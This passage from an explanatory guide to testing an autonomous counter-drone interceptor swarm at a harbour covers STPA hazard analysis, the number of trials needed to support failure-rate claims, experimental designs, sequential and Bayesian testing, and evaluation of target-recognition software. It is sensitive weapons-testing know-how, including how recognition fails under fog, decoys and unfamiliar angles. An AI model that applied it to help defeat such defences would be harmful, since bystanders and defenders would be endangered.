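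An interceptor can switch to "attack" only from "pursue", and the operator has 10 seconds to object before it does. If an update also let returning interceptors attack, the programmers would have to add the same delay before that switch, or the operator would have no chance to object.

A matrix for one drone does not describe the swarm. Twelve drones with four states each have about 16.8 million possible combinations of states, not counting whether each link is working. Testers need a way to find the dangerous combinations.

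### Looking for unsafe actions instead of broken parts

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking which parts could break and what would happen then. In a presentation for INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, Nancy Leveson objects that the tools for this are decades old and assume that component failures cause accidents. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control. Engineers using STPA identify which commands would be dangerous and what could lead a person or software to give them.

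*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft that crashes because its computer turns off the thrusters in mid-air. The landing legs vibrate as they unfold, the computer receives a touchdown signal, and it acts as if the craft were on the ground. This can happen without any part breaking, because the computer's process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls, is wrong. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* identifies incorrect process models as a frequent cause of accidents, and the label that the Patriot computer gave the Tornado fits this pattern.

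The analysis has four steps. In the harbour, it could run as follows.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is a police drone crashing onto the ferry terminal, and the hazard is an interceptor attacking a harmless craft. The matching constraint is that no interceptor may attack a craft after the operator has ordered a stop.

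They then draw a diagram of who controls what. The operator sends stop orders, the shared software assigns targets, and the interceptors carry out both. Positions, labels and states flow in the opposite direction.

In the third step, they take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the stop order, these are:

- The operator does not give it, and the interceptor attacks the police drone.
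- The operator gives it when the target is a real attack drone, which then reaches the tanks.
- It comes too late, after the interceptor can no longer turn away.
- It ends too soon, and an interceptor attacks the police drone after all.

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. In one scenario for a stop that ends too soon, one maker's interceptor is chasing the police drone and breaks off when the operator orders a stop. The shared software still labels the police drone as an attacker, and no interceptor is pursuing it, so within five seconds the software assigns the nearest free interceptor, which belongs to the other maker. If the operator is busy with another track for the next 10 seconds, that interceptor attacks.

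Apart from the original wrong label, everything in this sequence worked as specified. The coordination requirement even demanded the handover, because it treats an interceptor that has obeyed a stop order like one that has dropped out. The two requirements need a third to reconcile them:

> When the operator orders a stop, no interceptor from either maker pursues or attacks that craft until the operator lifts the order.

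Testing the stop button on one drone at a time would never reveal this fault. Testers would have to present a mislabelled police drone to a mixed group, stop the first pursuer and watch what the others do. The new rule also makes a mistaken stop more dangerous, because the whole swarm would ignore a real attacker. Testers should therefore measure how quickly the operator can cancel a mistaken stop.

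The guidebook describes a 2023 case in which a team used STPA on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not yet made its test flights. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between human and software were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe may itself have been unsafe. It is unclear from the case how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident, but an analysis that finds this many problems before a flight costs little compared with losing the aircraft.

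STPA has two main weaknesses. The first is that its results depend heavily on the analysts' skill. Thomas (2025) tries to reduce this dependence in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* by giving scenarios a formal structure that helps beginners who get stuck and lets reviewers look for gaps. The second is that STPA does not produce probabilities, so analysts could use it to find the faulty handover in the harbour but not to estimate how often it would occur.

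### Requirements that reward the wrong system

The guidebook warns that how an autonomous system does a task can matter as much as the end state, because allies and bystanders share the space. If a requirement counted only destroyed attackers, the swarm would fully meet it by destroying all six attack drones in a trial, even if two interceptors cut across the path of an ambulance helicopter. The guidebook also warns against copying human habits into requirements without a reason. For the harbour, it makes sense to require that interceptors stay at least 200 metres from crewed aircraft, since this protects people outside the swarm. Requiring them to patrol in pairs because pilots do would only restrict the designers.

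A requirement should not count only wrong attacks, because a swarm that never launched would get a perfect score. The directive's definition of failure helps to prevent this. It covers any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended, and the possible causes include operator error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. An attack drone that gets past a defensive swarm therefore counts as a failure, and the maker cannot excuse it on the grounds that the testers used a jammer. The directive's goal is to reduce unintended engagements without giving up the mission, so a requirement needs both a limit on wrong attacks and a minimum for successful defence.

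Suppose the makers offer two settings. The cautious one wrongly selects 1 in 10,000 harmless craft but stops only 60% of attack drones. The bolder one wrongly selects 1 in 1,000 and stops 95%. In a raid by six drones, an average of 2.4 would get past a swarm on the cautious setting and 0.3 past one on the bolder setting. The cautious setting would be the better choice if the requirement limited only wrong selections, but it would fail the pair of limits in the recognition requirement.

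A maker could still get around both requirements by programming the interceptors to return to base whenever haze sets in. The interceptors would then make no wrong selections in haze, and if the testers discarded those runs as incomplete, the missed attackers would also be left out of the record. The scoring rules should therefore count every attack drone that enters the circle in the stated conditions, including those that no interceptor tries to stop.

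## Choosing test conditions and the number of trials

Several of the harbour requirements set a maximum rate, such as one wrong selection in 1,000 encounters, that applies in every stated condition. Testers cannot observe the true rate directly, so they have to work out which rates could plausibly have produced the number of failures they saw in a given number of trials.

### What a clean record supports

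If a system fails in a proportion p of trials, and no trial affects another, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out a failure rate if it would produce so good a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that n clean trials leave plausible is therefore the solution of this equation:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system completes 299 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995 trials without a failure. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

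A single failure makes this much harder. Testers then have to add the chance of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)^(n − 1), to the left-hand side, and "below 1%" takes 473 trials instead of 299. For the harbour, the numbers are:

| Requirement | Permitted failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stops nine in ten wrong selections | 10% | 29 | 46 |
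| Swarm selects 95 in 100 attack drones in time | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Interceptor obeys a stop order within 2 seconds | 1% (assumed) | 299 | 473 |
| Swarm wrongly selects at most 1 in 1,000 harmless craft | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The stopping requirement originally had no acceptable failure rate. Taken literally, it permits no failures, and no number of trials could prove that the system never fails. The table is therefore based on the assumption that the buyer accepts one failure in 100.

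Testers can collect the 2,995 encounters in the last row by disabling the interceptors' weapons and counting wrong selections among the port's ordinary traffic. At 50 harmless craft a day, this takes 60 days. But the limit applies in each condition, so testers also need 2,995 encounters in haze. If only 5% of encounters happen in haze, the port supplies 2.5 of them a day, and collecting enough takes more than three years.

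Splitting a fixed number of trials between conditions weakens the claim testers can make about each one. Suppose they run 299 trials without a failure, divided equally among the eight combinations of day or night, clear air or haze, and light or heavy boat traffic. Each combination gets about 37 trials, which is only enough to support a failure rate below 8%. The 299 trials together still support a rate below 1%, but only for that mix of conditions.

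Good systems can also fail zero-failure tests. An interceptor that ignores one stop order in 1,000 is ten times better than the assumed requirement, but it would fail a 299-trial test 26% of the time. If the plan allows one failure in 473 trials, the same interceptor would fail 8% of the time. Testers must choose between these plans before they start. If they begin with 299 trials and extend to 473 only when a failure occurs, an interceptor that fails 1% of the time gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

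Published drone trials are mostly far too small to show that a failure rate is low. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) tested a camera system that helps drones avoid other aircraft, with two flights per configuration. Two flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 78%, at 95% confidence. Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues (2025), in *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system*, reviewed 15 earlier studies of drones that navigate by themselves, with forest flight in mind. Only four of the studies reported a success rate for flights in real forest. In another of the 15, a swarm crossed a forest once.

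### Varying several conditions at once

With so few trials available, the choice of test conditions matters. In a designed experiment, testers choose the factors they will vary, such as visibility, and the levels of each factor, such as 2 and 10 kilometres. They then choose combinations of levels that let them separate each factor's effect from the others.

Many teams instead start from a baseline and change one factor at a time. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) compares this approach with a factorial design in an example with four factors. Changing one factor at a time, the team runs the baseline and four variations 20 times each, for 100 runs. The factorial design tests all 16 combinations of two levels per factor six times each, for 96 runs. It estimates each factor's effect by comparing 48 runs with 48 others, instead of 20 with 20. It can also reveal interactions,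 where the effect of one factor depends on another.

In the harbour, suppose 2% of attack drones get through in clear air with working radio links, 4% in haze alone and 4% under jamming alone. With haze and jamming together, the true figure could be 30%, because an interceptor that cannot see the target may depend on the shared radar picture, which jamming cuts off. Someone who had varied one factor at a time might expect about 6%.

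Karhunen and colleagues found an interaction of this kind in real flights. They flew a small drone through 60 metres of forest, using laser ranging to avoid trees, and improved its software after the first 33 flights. They then made 15 flights in each of four combinations. The table shows how many succeeded:

| Forest | Target speed 1 m/s | Target speed 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
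| Difficult | 15 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

A tester who started with slow flights in the medium forest and changed one factor at a time would have concluded that neither higher speed nor denser trees caused more failures. The drop from 15 successful flights to 5 at higher speed in the difficult forest is too large to blame on luck. If speed made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 10,000 experiments. The better score in the denser forest at low speed is weaker evidence of a real difference. If both forests were equally hard, all three failures would occur in the medium one about one time in nine.

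The same flights show why the order of trials matters. The fast flights in the medium forest took place over three days. On the first day, the leaves were moist and mostly stayed on the ground, but on later days dry leaves flew up around the drone, which treated them as obstacles. It made sharp moves to avoid leaves three times in the first seven flights and 13 times in the last eight. If one version of the software had flown on the moist day and another on the dry days, the difference in leaves could have determined which version looked better.

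Testers usually randomise the order in which they run the combinations, so that unnoticed changes do not line up with any factor. But they cannot randomise the weather, and the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems tells planners to allow for such limits. At the harbour, testers could wait for a hazy day, run every combination of jamming and boat traffic in random order, and do the same on a clear day. They would need several days of each kind, or they could mistake the peculiarities of one day for the effect of haze.

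Department of Defense regulations require scientific test design of this general kind. It works well when an effect is large or when testers can measure something finer than pass or fail. If they record how far from the tanks the swarm selects each attack drone, they may see the distance shrinking in haze long before it falls below the required 2 kilometres. A factorial design is much less useful for detecting wrong selections that occur at a rate of one in 1,000, because 96 runs will probably contain none. It also cannot show the effect of a factor that testers did not vary or record.

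### Covering every pair

A full factorial design, which tests every combination of factor levels, soon becomes impossible as factors are added. Thirteen factors with three levels each make 1,594,323 combinations. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) describes a tool that telephone engineers used to choose a small number of software tests from such sets. The paper gives a table of 15 tests that together include every pair of levels of any two of the 13 factors. Changing one factor at a time would take 27 tests and cover only 390 of the 702 pairs.

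This is possible because each test covers many pairs at once. Thirteen factors form 78 pairs of factors, so a single run covers 78 of the 702 pairs of levels. A harbour version with four factors needs only nine runs out of 81 combinations:

| Run | Visibility | Wind | Boats | Radio links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 km | Calm | None | Working |
| 2 | 2 km | 6 m/s | 15 | Intermittent |
| 3 | 2 km | 12 m/s | 30 | Jammed |
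| 4 | 5 km | Calm | 15 | Jammed |
| 5 | 5 km | 6 m/s | 30 | Working |
| 6 | 5 km | 12 m/s | None | Intermittent |
| 7 | 10 km | Calm | 30 | Intermittent |
| 8 | 10 km | 6 m/s | None | Jammed |
| 9 | 10 km | 12 m/s | 15 | Working |

Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. The smallest possible size is generally unknown, according to the US standards agency NIST, so testers use software to search for a small one.

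The nine runs include only a third of the possible triples. Only run 3 combines jamming with the thickest haze, and it does so in a strong wind. The plan will therefore miss a failure that occurs only with jamming, the thickest haze and calm air, even though haze and calm air often occur together. It can also miss a fault that depends on the order of events, such as jamming that starts just after an interceptor has claimed a target. Because the plan tests each pair of levels only once, it will usually miss a failure that a pair causes one time in ten.

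The case for covering pairs is that most software faults seem to need only a few settings to coincide. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that one value alone triggered about 40% of failures in a web server, two together triggered another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. Covering pairs would therefore have exposed roughly 70% of these failures, and covering triples almost 90%. Cohen and colleagues also found new defects in software modules that had already been tested.

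*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, points out that combinatorial testing assumes that most failures come from interactions between a few factors. It is less clear that this holds for software that recognises objects. A web server's settings are mostly distinct options, whereas an image of a drone may become unrecognisable because haze, glare, motion blur and distance each degrade it slightly. A sensible plan for the harbour would cover every pair of factors, and every triple of the factors that affect what the interceptors can see or communicate.

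Testers can also check which combinations of conditions were covered by trials that they did not plan this way. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, explains how to measure the share of combinations that any existing set of tests covers. If the harbour swarm has already made 60 flights, a count may show that none took place at night in heavy boat traffic. Such a count could also help with the Department of Defense manual's check of how closely test data match the place of use, because that check can compare the combinations present in each.

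### Stopping early

A test with a fixed number of trials wastes some of them if the result is obvious early. Karhunen and colleagues stopped flying their original software at the higher speed after it failed all three trials, to avoid wrecking the drone. Stopping was sensible, although three failures show only that the success rate is probably below 63%.

Sequential testing sets the rules for stopping in advance. The classic method, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two hypotheses after every trial. Suppose the harbour testers want to accept the swarm if it fails the coordination requirement in 1% of runs and reject it if it fails in 5%. They start with a score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, because success is slightly less likely at the 5% failure rate. Each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. They accept the swarm if the score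 falls to 1/19 and reject it if the score reaches 19. These limits keep the chance of rejecting a swarm with the 1% failure rate, and of accepting one with the 5% rate, to about 5% each.

A swarm with no failures passes after 72 runs, and each failure adds about 40 runs. A swarm that fails twice in the first eight runs is rejected. A fixed-size test with the same error limits takes 181 runs and allows four failures. The sequential test saves fewer runs when the true failure rate lies between the two hypothesized rates, because the score can stay between the pass and fail limits for a long time. Planners therefore usually also set a maximum number of runs.

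Modern sequential rules can compare two systems whose success rates are both unknown. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues tested several on robot tasks in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). Two versions of a towel-folding program succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs each, and the rules would have found the better one after 17 to 23 runs of each version. When a robot put a carrot on a plate in two slightly different settings, with success rates of 59% and 68%, none of the rules reached a decision after 100 runs in each. In a simulated block-stacking task with success rates of 0% and 3%, the paper's new rule needed 225 runs of each program, while two older rules needed 329 and 417. This last case is closest to a weapon test, where the important events are also rare.

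Testers cannot get these savings by repeatedly applying an ordinary fixed-size test as results arrive. Snyder and colleagues simulated this and found that it too often led to the conclusion that there was a difference when there was none. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking several robot programs, where every extra comparison is another chance of a false result. A port choosing among five versions of the swarm would have ten pairs to compare.

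Repeating only the failed trials can inflate the pass rate. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a study of AI models that direct drones, reports doing this after its researchers fixed faults in their server and relaxed some scoring rules. They repeated failed or cut-off trials but never replaced a pass, so the repeats could only raise the pass rates. On one flight-control program, 22 of 49 failures became passes. The researchers also repeated 17 trials that had passed, and only 14 passed again, so some of the 22 could have been luck. If a harbour swarm passes 80% of its runs and testers repeat each failure once, its apparent pass rate rises to 96% without any improvement in the swarm. When a fault in the test equipment spoils some runs, testers should repeat every run that the fault could have affected, including the passes.

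### Adding what testers already know

The methods so far ignore earlier evidence. Bayesian statistics can include it in a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seems before the new trials, which is then updated with the results. This gives the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which is probably what an approving official wants to know. The 95% in the zero-failure calculation instead means that a system with a failure rate at the limit would pass only 5% of the time.

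Suppose the harbour interceptors ignored ten of 1,000 stop orders in simulation. The testers judge that ten simulated orders are worth one live order, so they count this as one failure and 99 successes. A standard formula, the beta distribution, turns these two counts into a probability for every possible failure rate. It gives a 63% probability that the rate is below 1%. Next, the testers give 200 live stop orders and the interceptors obey them all. The counts become 1 and 299, and the probability rises:

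1 − 0.99^299 = 95%

The testers needed 200 live trials instead of 299 because the simulation replaced the other 99. If one of the live orders had failed, the counts would have been 2 and 298, and the probability would have been only 80%.

The weakness of this method is that the ten-to-one exchange rate is a judgement. A reviewer who distrusts the simulator might start with counts of 1 and 1, which treat all failure rates as equally likely. The same 200 clean trials would then give 87%. Testers should therefore report the result for more than one prior and explain how they chose the exchange rate. They must make a similar judgement about how much to count trials from before a software update.

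### Where the calculations go wrong

In their simple forms, all these methods assume that trials are independent. If every encounter on a given day goes the same way because the light and the sensor settings are the same, then 300 clean encounters over ten days amount to ten trials, and they support a claim that the error rate is below 26%, not below 1%. Drones that run the same software can also share errors, so twelve interceptors watching one police drone do not provide twelve trials. The remedy is to spread trials over many days, places, crews and individual drones, and to count a group of similar encounters as one trial if their independence is in doubt.

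The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the swarm wrongly selects 0.1% of harmless craft in clear air and 4% in haze. If 5% of the test encounters are hazy, the overall rate is about 0.3%. In a winter month when half of the encounters are hazy, it is about 2%. Testers can correct for this by reporting each condition separately and weighting the results by how common each condition is in the expected season, but only for conditions that they tested.

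An enemy is harder to allow for, because an enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose the swarm always misses an attack drone that flies low out of the sun along a ferry's wake, and one in 1,000 randomly chosen test approaches looks like this. A random test of 299 approaches has a 74% chance of never including one. An attacker who discovers the weakness can use it every time, and the swarm will then miss every attack. Random trials estimate how the swarm copes with ordinary traffic. For attacks, testers also need a hostile team that is free to look for the worst case, perhaps with the help of automated searches in simulation. They should report that team's results separately, because averaging them with the random trials would produce a failure rate that is wrong for both ordinary traffic and attacks.

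### Can trials rule out a rare failure?

Trials can never show that a rare and terrible failure is impossible, because no finite number of clean trials brings the upper limit on its rate to zero. Often, even showing that the failure is rare enough would take too many trials to be practical. To support a claim of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours by trials alone, an aircraft maker would need three billion clean hours, or 1,000 aircraft flying without a break for about 340 years. For the harbour, showing directly that the swarm and its operator together make at most one wrong attack in 10,000 encounters would take 29,956 clean encounters in a single condition.

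The best reply is that trials need not supply all the evidence. The harbour requirements already set separate limits for the software's wrong selections and the operator's missed stops, and testing each limit separately takes only 2,995 encounters without a wrong selection and 29 staged errors. Confidence in the combined figure may be as low as 90%, since either estimate could be wrong. The larger risk is that the two kinds of error are related. If the software mistakes a police drone for an attacker in haze, the operator may do the same, so the staged errors must include mistakes that the software actually makes.

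Engineers can do some of the remaining work with mathematical proof. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous ways to check a system, as a complement to physical tests. Engineers might prove that the interceptor's code can never switch from "return" to "attack". Trials would then only have to check that the real drone matches the proof's assumptions. Engineers cannot prove that the software will recognise every police drone, because nobody can write down exactly what all police drones look like to a camera.

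The same guidebook argues, in its advice on teams of people and machines, that test outcomes alone cover too few situations and that testers must also find out whether the system made its decisions for valid reasons. If recordings show that the harbour software spares police drones only because they send a radio reply identifying them as friendly, testers learn almost nothing from 1,000 error-free encounters with working radios about how the software would treat a police drone whose radio has failed. They would learn more from a few dozen encounters with the radio off.

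These arguments reduce the number of trials needed, but each relies on an assumption that itself needs checking. Aviation shows why some live trials remain necessary. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2025 review, explains that developers of these systems fly only a few encounters, in geometries that keep the aircraft safely apart.

These flights are meant to expose problems in the design and the test methods, not to prove that a system meets its safety requirements. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* also describes a trial introduction of TCAS, the collision-warning system on airliners, which revealed several surveillance problems and led to changes in when the system alerts pilots. This is a reason to use the harbour's limited live trials where the simulations and proofs are least trustworthy, such as mixed groups of interceptors in haze with jammed links, before adding more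 runs on clear days.

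## Testing the recognition of targets

Testing the harbour's recognition requirement takes thousands of encounters in every stated condition, far more than anyone can stage with real aircraft, so testers mostly use recordings. People label the objects in video, thermal images, radar data or sound. The recognition software then processes the same recordings, and the testers compare its output with the labels. They check whether the software detects each object and whether it classifies the object correctly, for instance as an attack drone, a police drone or a gull.

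### Four sets of data

Manual 5000.101 of the Department of Defense divides the data into four sets:

| Set | Purpose | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The software learns from it | Developers |
| Validation | Developers check progress during training and adjust settings | Developers |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model | Both |
| Independent test | Testers judge how the model will perform in operation | Testers only |

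The independent test set must not share any instances with the other three sets. It has to represent real operations, and it includes cases like those in the training data, new cases, and faulty inputs. For the harbour, it could contain ordinary police drones, a survey drone that went on sale last month, and video from a camera with salt on its lens. According to the manual, the set should grow over time.

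A score on the independent set can be misleading even if developers don't cheat by training on it. Suppose a maker tries 20 versions of its software on the same 100 recordings of attack drones, and each version would recognise 90% of attack drones in the long run. If luck affects each version separately, the best of the 20 will typically score about 95%, but it will still recognise only 90% of attack drones in the long run. Testers should therefore limit how often they tell a maker its score on the independent set.

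Testers also need to check the labels. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, examined public collections of thermal drone images and found that some labels marked a patch with little or no drone in it. If one label in 100 is wrong, testers cannot use the data to tell whether software wrongly selects one harmless craft in 1,000. They should recheck every apparent mistake and a random sample of the apparent successes, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong label is counted as a success.

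### What to count

Recall is the share of hostile objects that the software flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged objects that are hostile.

Suppose 1,000 objects come within range of the harbour's sensors and 10 of them are attack drones. The software has 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. On average, the results are:

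| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |

About two thirds of the alarms are wrong (19.8 of 29.3), so precision is only 32%. Harmless objects outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1, so mistaking even a small share of them for hostile ones causes many false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading here. It is 98%, but software that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

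If half the objects in the test set were hostile, the same software would have a precision of 98%. Testers should therefore measure recall and the false-alarm rate, and then calculate precision for the traffic they expect. At the harbour, 50 harmless craft a day make 18,250 a year, so software that just meets the limit of one wrong selection in 1,000 would make about 18 wrong selections a year. If six drones raided the port once in that year, the software would correctly select five or six of them. About three quarters of its selections would then be wrong, and the operator might come to expect a false alarm each time.

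The term "false alarm" also covers several quantities. Lenhard and colleagues report the share of detections that are wrong, which would be 68% in the example above, not 2%. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), a study of drones that search for missing people, counts false alarms per image. One of its goals was 0.1 per image. At 25 images a second, that would be 2.5 false alarms a second, although many would be repeated detections of the same object.

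The software scores each detection and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold, so recall and false alarms both depend on where the threshold is set. Lowering it catches more attackers but also flags more harmless craft. Even at the same threshold, it can be hard to tell which of two detectors is better. Lenhard and colleagues trained two detectors on the same images and ran them at the same threshold. One missed 42% of drones, and 37% of its detections were wrong. The other missed 54%, but only 3% of its detections were wrong.

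It is fairer to compare detectors at the same false-alarm rate. *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of detecting drones by sound, uses a rate of 1%. At that rate, its neural network detected 93.8% of drones and a simpler method detected 72.3%. The harbour's limit is a tenth of that rate, so testers would have to set a stricter threshold and measure recall again.

Testers must also decide what counts as a correct detection. Usually, the software draws a box around the object, and testers divide the area this box shares with the labelled box by the total area the two cover. A common pass mark is 0.5. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which deals with people in infrared images from drones, points out that this is harsh on tiny objects. A box 4 pixels wide and 12 high that is 2 pixels too far to one side scores 0.33 and fails, although it is visibly on the person. For an interceptor, a better test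 is probably whether the detection would lead it to the right craft.

A detector's score per image also differs from its score per craft. In the tests by Lenhard and colleagues, even the best detectors missed more than 40% of the drones visible in individual images. At the harbour, the swarm has 60 seconds to select an attack drone, from when the drone enters the circle to when it is 2 kilometres from the tanks. A camera might record 1,500 images in that time. Software that misses the drone in 600 of them may still select it in time if the misses are scattered, but if they are consecutive, the drone flies 1.2 kilometres undetected.

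### When confidence is wrong

Software is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection under changed conditions, gives the usual example that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Testers check this by grouping detections by score and counting the correct ones in each group.

In 2021, the US Air Force found that an experimental targeting program was right about 25% of the time on data from an unfamiliar sensor, although its confidence was 90%. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports this from an account by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official. The program had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, while the second sensor looked for several missiles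 from almost directly above. Simpson blamed the training data.

He does not give the number of images, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, his account does not show which change caused the errors. But it does show why a confidence threshold may offer little protection. The harbour interceptors are not allowed to attack anything that the software cannot identify. If that rule means "attack only at 90% confidence or more", software this badly calibrated would keep attacking.

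Adjusting a model's confidence scores helps only in familiar conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify images taken from above. The researchers used clean images to rescale one model's confidence, then tested it under heavy cloud. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before the adjustment and 0.403 after it. The adjustment could not correct for cloud because it was based on no cloudy images.

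Good calibration does not make software accurate. A program that is right 25% of the time and reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is useful only for deciding when to ask a person. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes experiments on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Testers should therefore fix the threshold that the weapon will use, then measure recall, false alarms and calibration in new conditions. Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's threshold at one location and found that it produced between 1.7 and 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended at new locations.

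### Changing the conditions

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition in radar images, distinguishes standard operating conditions, which resemble the training data, from extended operating conditions, in which the target, its surroundings or the sensor differ from that data. A test plan for the harbour needs to vary all three.

**Weather.** *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested drone detection on the same videos with ten levels of artificial fog. Recall was 92% in clear air and 38% at the third-lightest level. Testing only in clear air and the thickest fog would have shown that the detector fails, but not how little fog it takes. Training on foggy images improved detection a lot at moderate levels but lowered the overall score in clear air by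 9%.

Artificial fog lets testers vary the fog while keeping the rest of the scene identical, which is never possible in real weather. But the result depends on how they make the fog. Levy Birkental and colleagues mostly used fog that was thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. When they spread it evenly, the overall score at the heaviest fog level was five times higher. Their fog levels also do not correspond to visibility in kilometres. Harbour testers could use such images to find roughly how heavy the fog is when recognition starts to fail, but they would need recordings from real hazy days to show that recognition works at 2 kilometres' visibility.

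*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured the effect of viewing angle alone. It used images from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a radar collection that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle and deliberately varies the scenes and angles. Software trained at a single angle was right 83–89% of the time at that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Guessing would score 2.5%. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

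Shaya suggests a safeguard that doesn't require better software. Because the system has data on its viewing angle, it can pass the image to a person when that angle is too far from any in the training data. Testers could check this rule at the harbour by flying targets at angles above and below those in the training data.

**Sensor changes and faults.** Lenhard and colleagues used recordings of the same flights from two thermal cameras. A detector trained on the first camera's images scored 0.46 out of 1 on the second camera's images, while a detector trained on the second camera's images scored 0.69. On the first camera's images, a detector trained on the second camera scored almost as well as one trained on the first. The harbour's two makers may use different cameras, so testers need separate results for each before they test what happens when the two give different results for the same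 craft.

Even one camera's image can change from moment to moment. In one recording, the detector lost a drone that was still visible just after the contrast of the whole picture shifted, probably because the camera had adjusted itself. Text that a camera had added to the image also caused false detections. Testers can add dirt, blur, dead pixels, frozen images and sudden contrast changes to recordings, and check whether the software reports a fault or continues as if the picture were normal.

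**Unfamiliar objects.** Software may mislabel an unknown object as a known one. Lenhard and colleagues saw aircraft repeatedly labelled as drones. Shaya found that adding training data can make this worse. When vehicles were shown at an angle 45 degrees from any in the training images, the software recognised 22% of them. Shaya then added training images at the new angle for 30 of the 40 vehicle types. Accuracy on the other ten types fell to 9%, and the software labelled about 90% of their images as one of the 30. It had apparently learned that any vehicle seen from that angle was one of those 30 types.

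Something similar could happen at the harbour if a maker added night images of the three known attack drones to the training data but none of police drones. The software might then treat darkness as a sign of an attack drone. Testers should check which combinations of object and condition are missing from the training data and test the software on those.

**Decoys and altered inputs.** The manual requires tests of whether an enemy can deceive the software or tamper with the data it learns from. An enemy might use decoys to draw interceptors towards worthless objects, disguise an attacker as something harmless, or alter the data between the sensor and the software. For each of these methods, testers should count the attackers the software missed separately from the harmless craft it wrongly selected. They should also restrict access to the detailed results, which would show an enemy how to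 defeat the system.

### How a good score can mislead

The most common fault is a test set that resembles the training set too closely. The manual bans sharing instances between the two sets, but this does not prevent the problem. Two images taken a fraction of a second apart are different instances, but they show the same drone against the same cloud.

In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) measured how much scores rise for software that identifies drones by their radio signals when parts of the same recording are used for both training and testing. The public data contained only four recordings of each of two drone types, cut into many short segments. The software scored 0.74 out of 1 when segments from the same recordings were in both sets. When Shulman tested it on recordings kept entirely out of training, it scored 0.46, no better than guessing between the two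 types, because it had learned to recognise the recordings instead of the drones.

The drop is sometimes smaller. In *EchoHawk*, one method's detection rate fell only from 94% to 88% when the researchers separated the recording sessions. Venkat and Anjali found that recall on thermal images of people fell from 33% to 12%, though they had to infer where one recording ended and the next began. In one version of another public collection, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. Harbour testers should keep entire days, places and individual drones out of the training data, and search for copies.

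Software can also identify a target from its background. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every radar image and trained the software on what was left, and it was still 63% accurate across the 40 types. Software trained on complete images fell from 97% accuracy to 23% on scenes that were not in the training data. Software given only the vehicle did better on those scenes, at 31%, because it could not rely on a familiar background. Harbour testers can run a similar check by removing the drone from each picture. If the software still reports an attack drone, it is responding to something else in the picture.

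Software can score better on synthetic images than on real ones because synthetic images can leave out what makes real ones difficult. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 synthetic images to train detectors. Two of the three families of detector they tried did worse on real images when trained on these than when trained on just 100 real images. Training on both sets worked better than training on the 100 real images alone.

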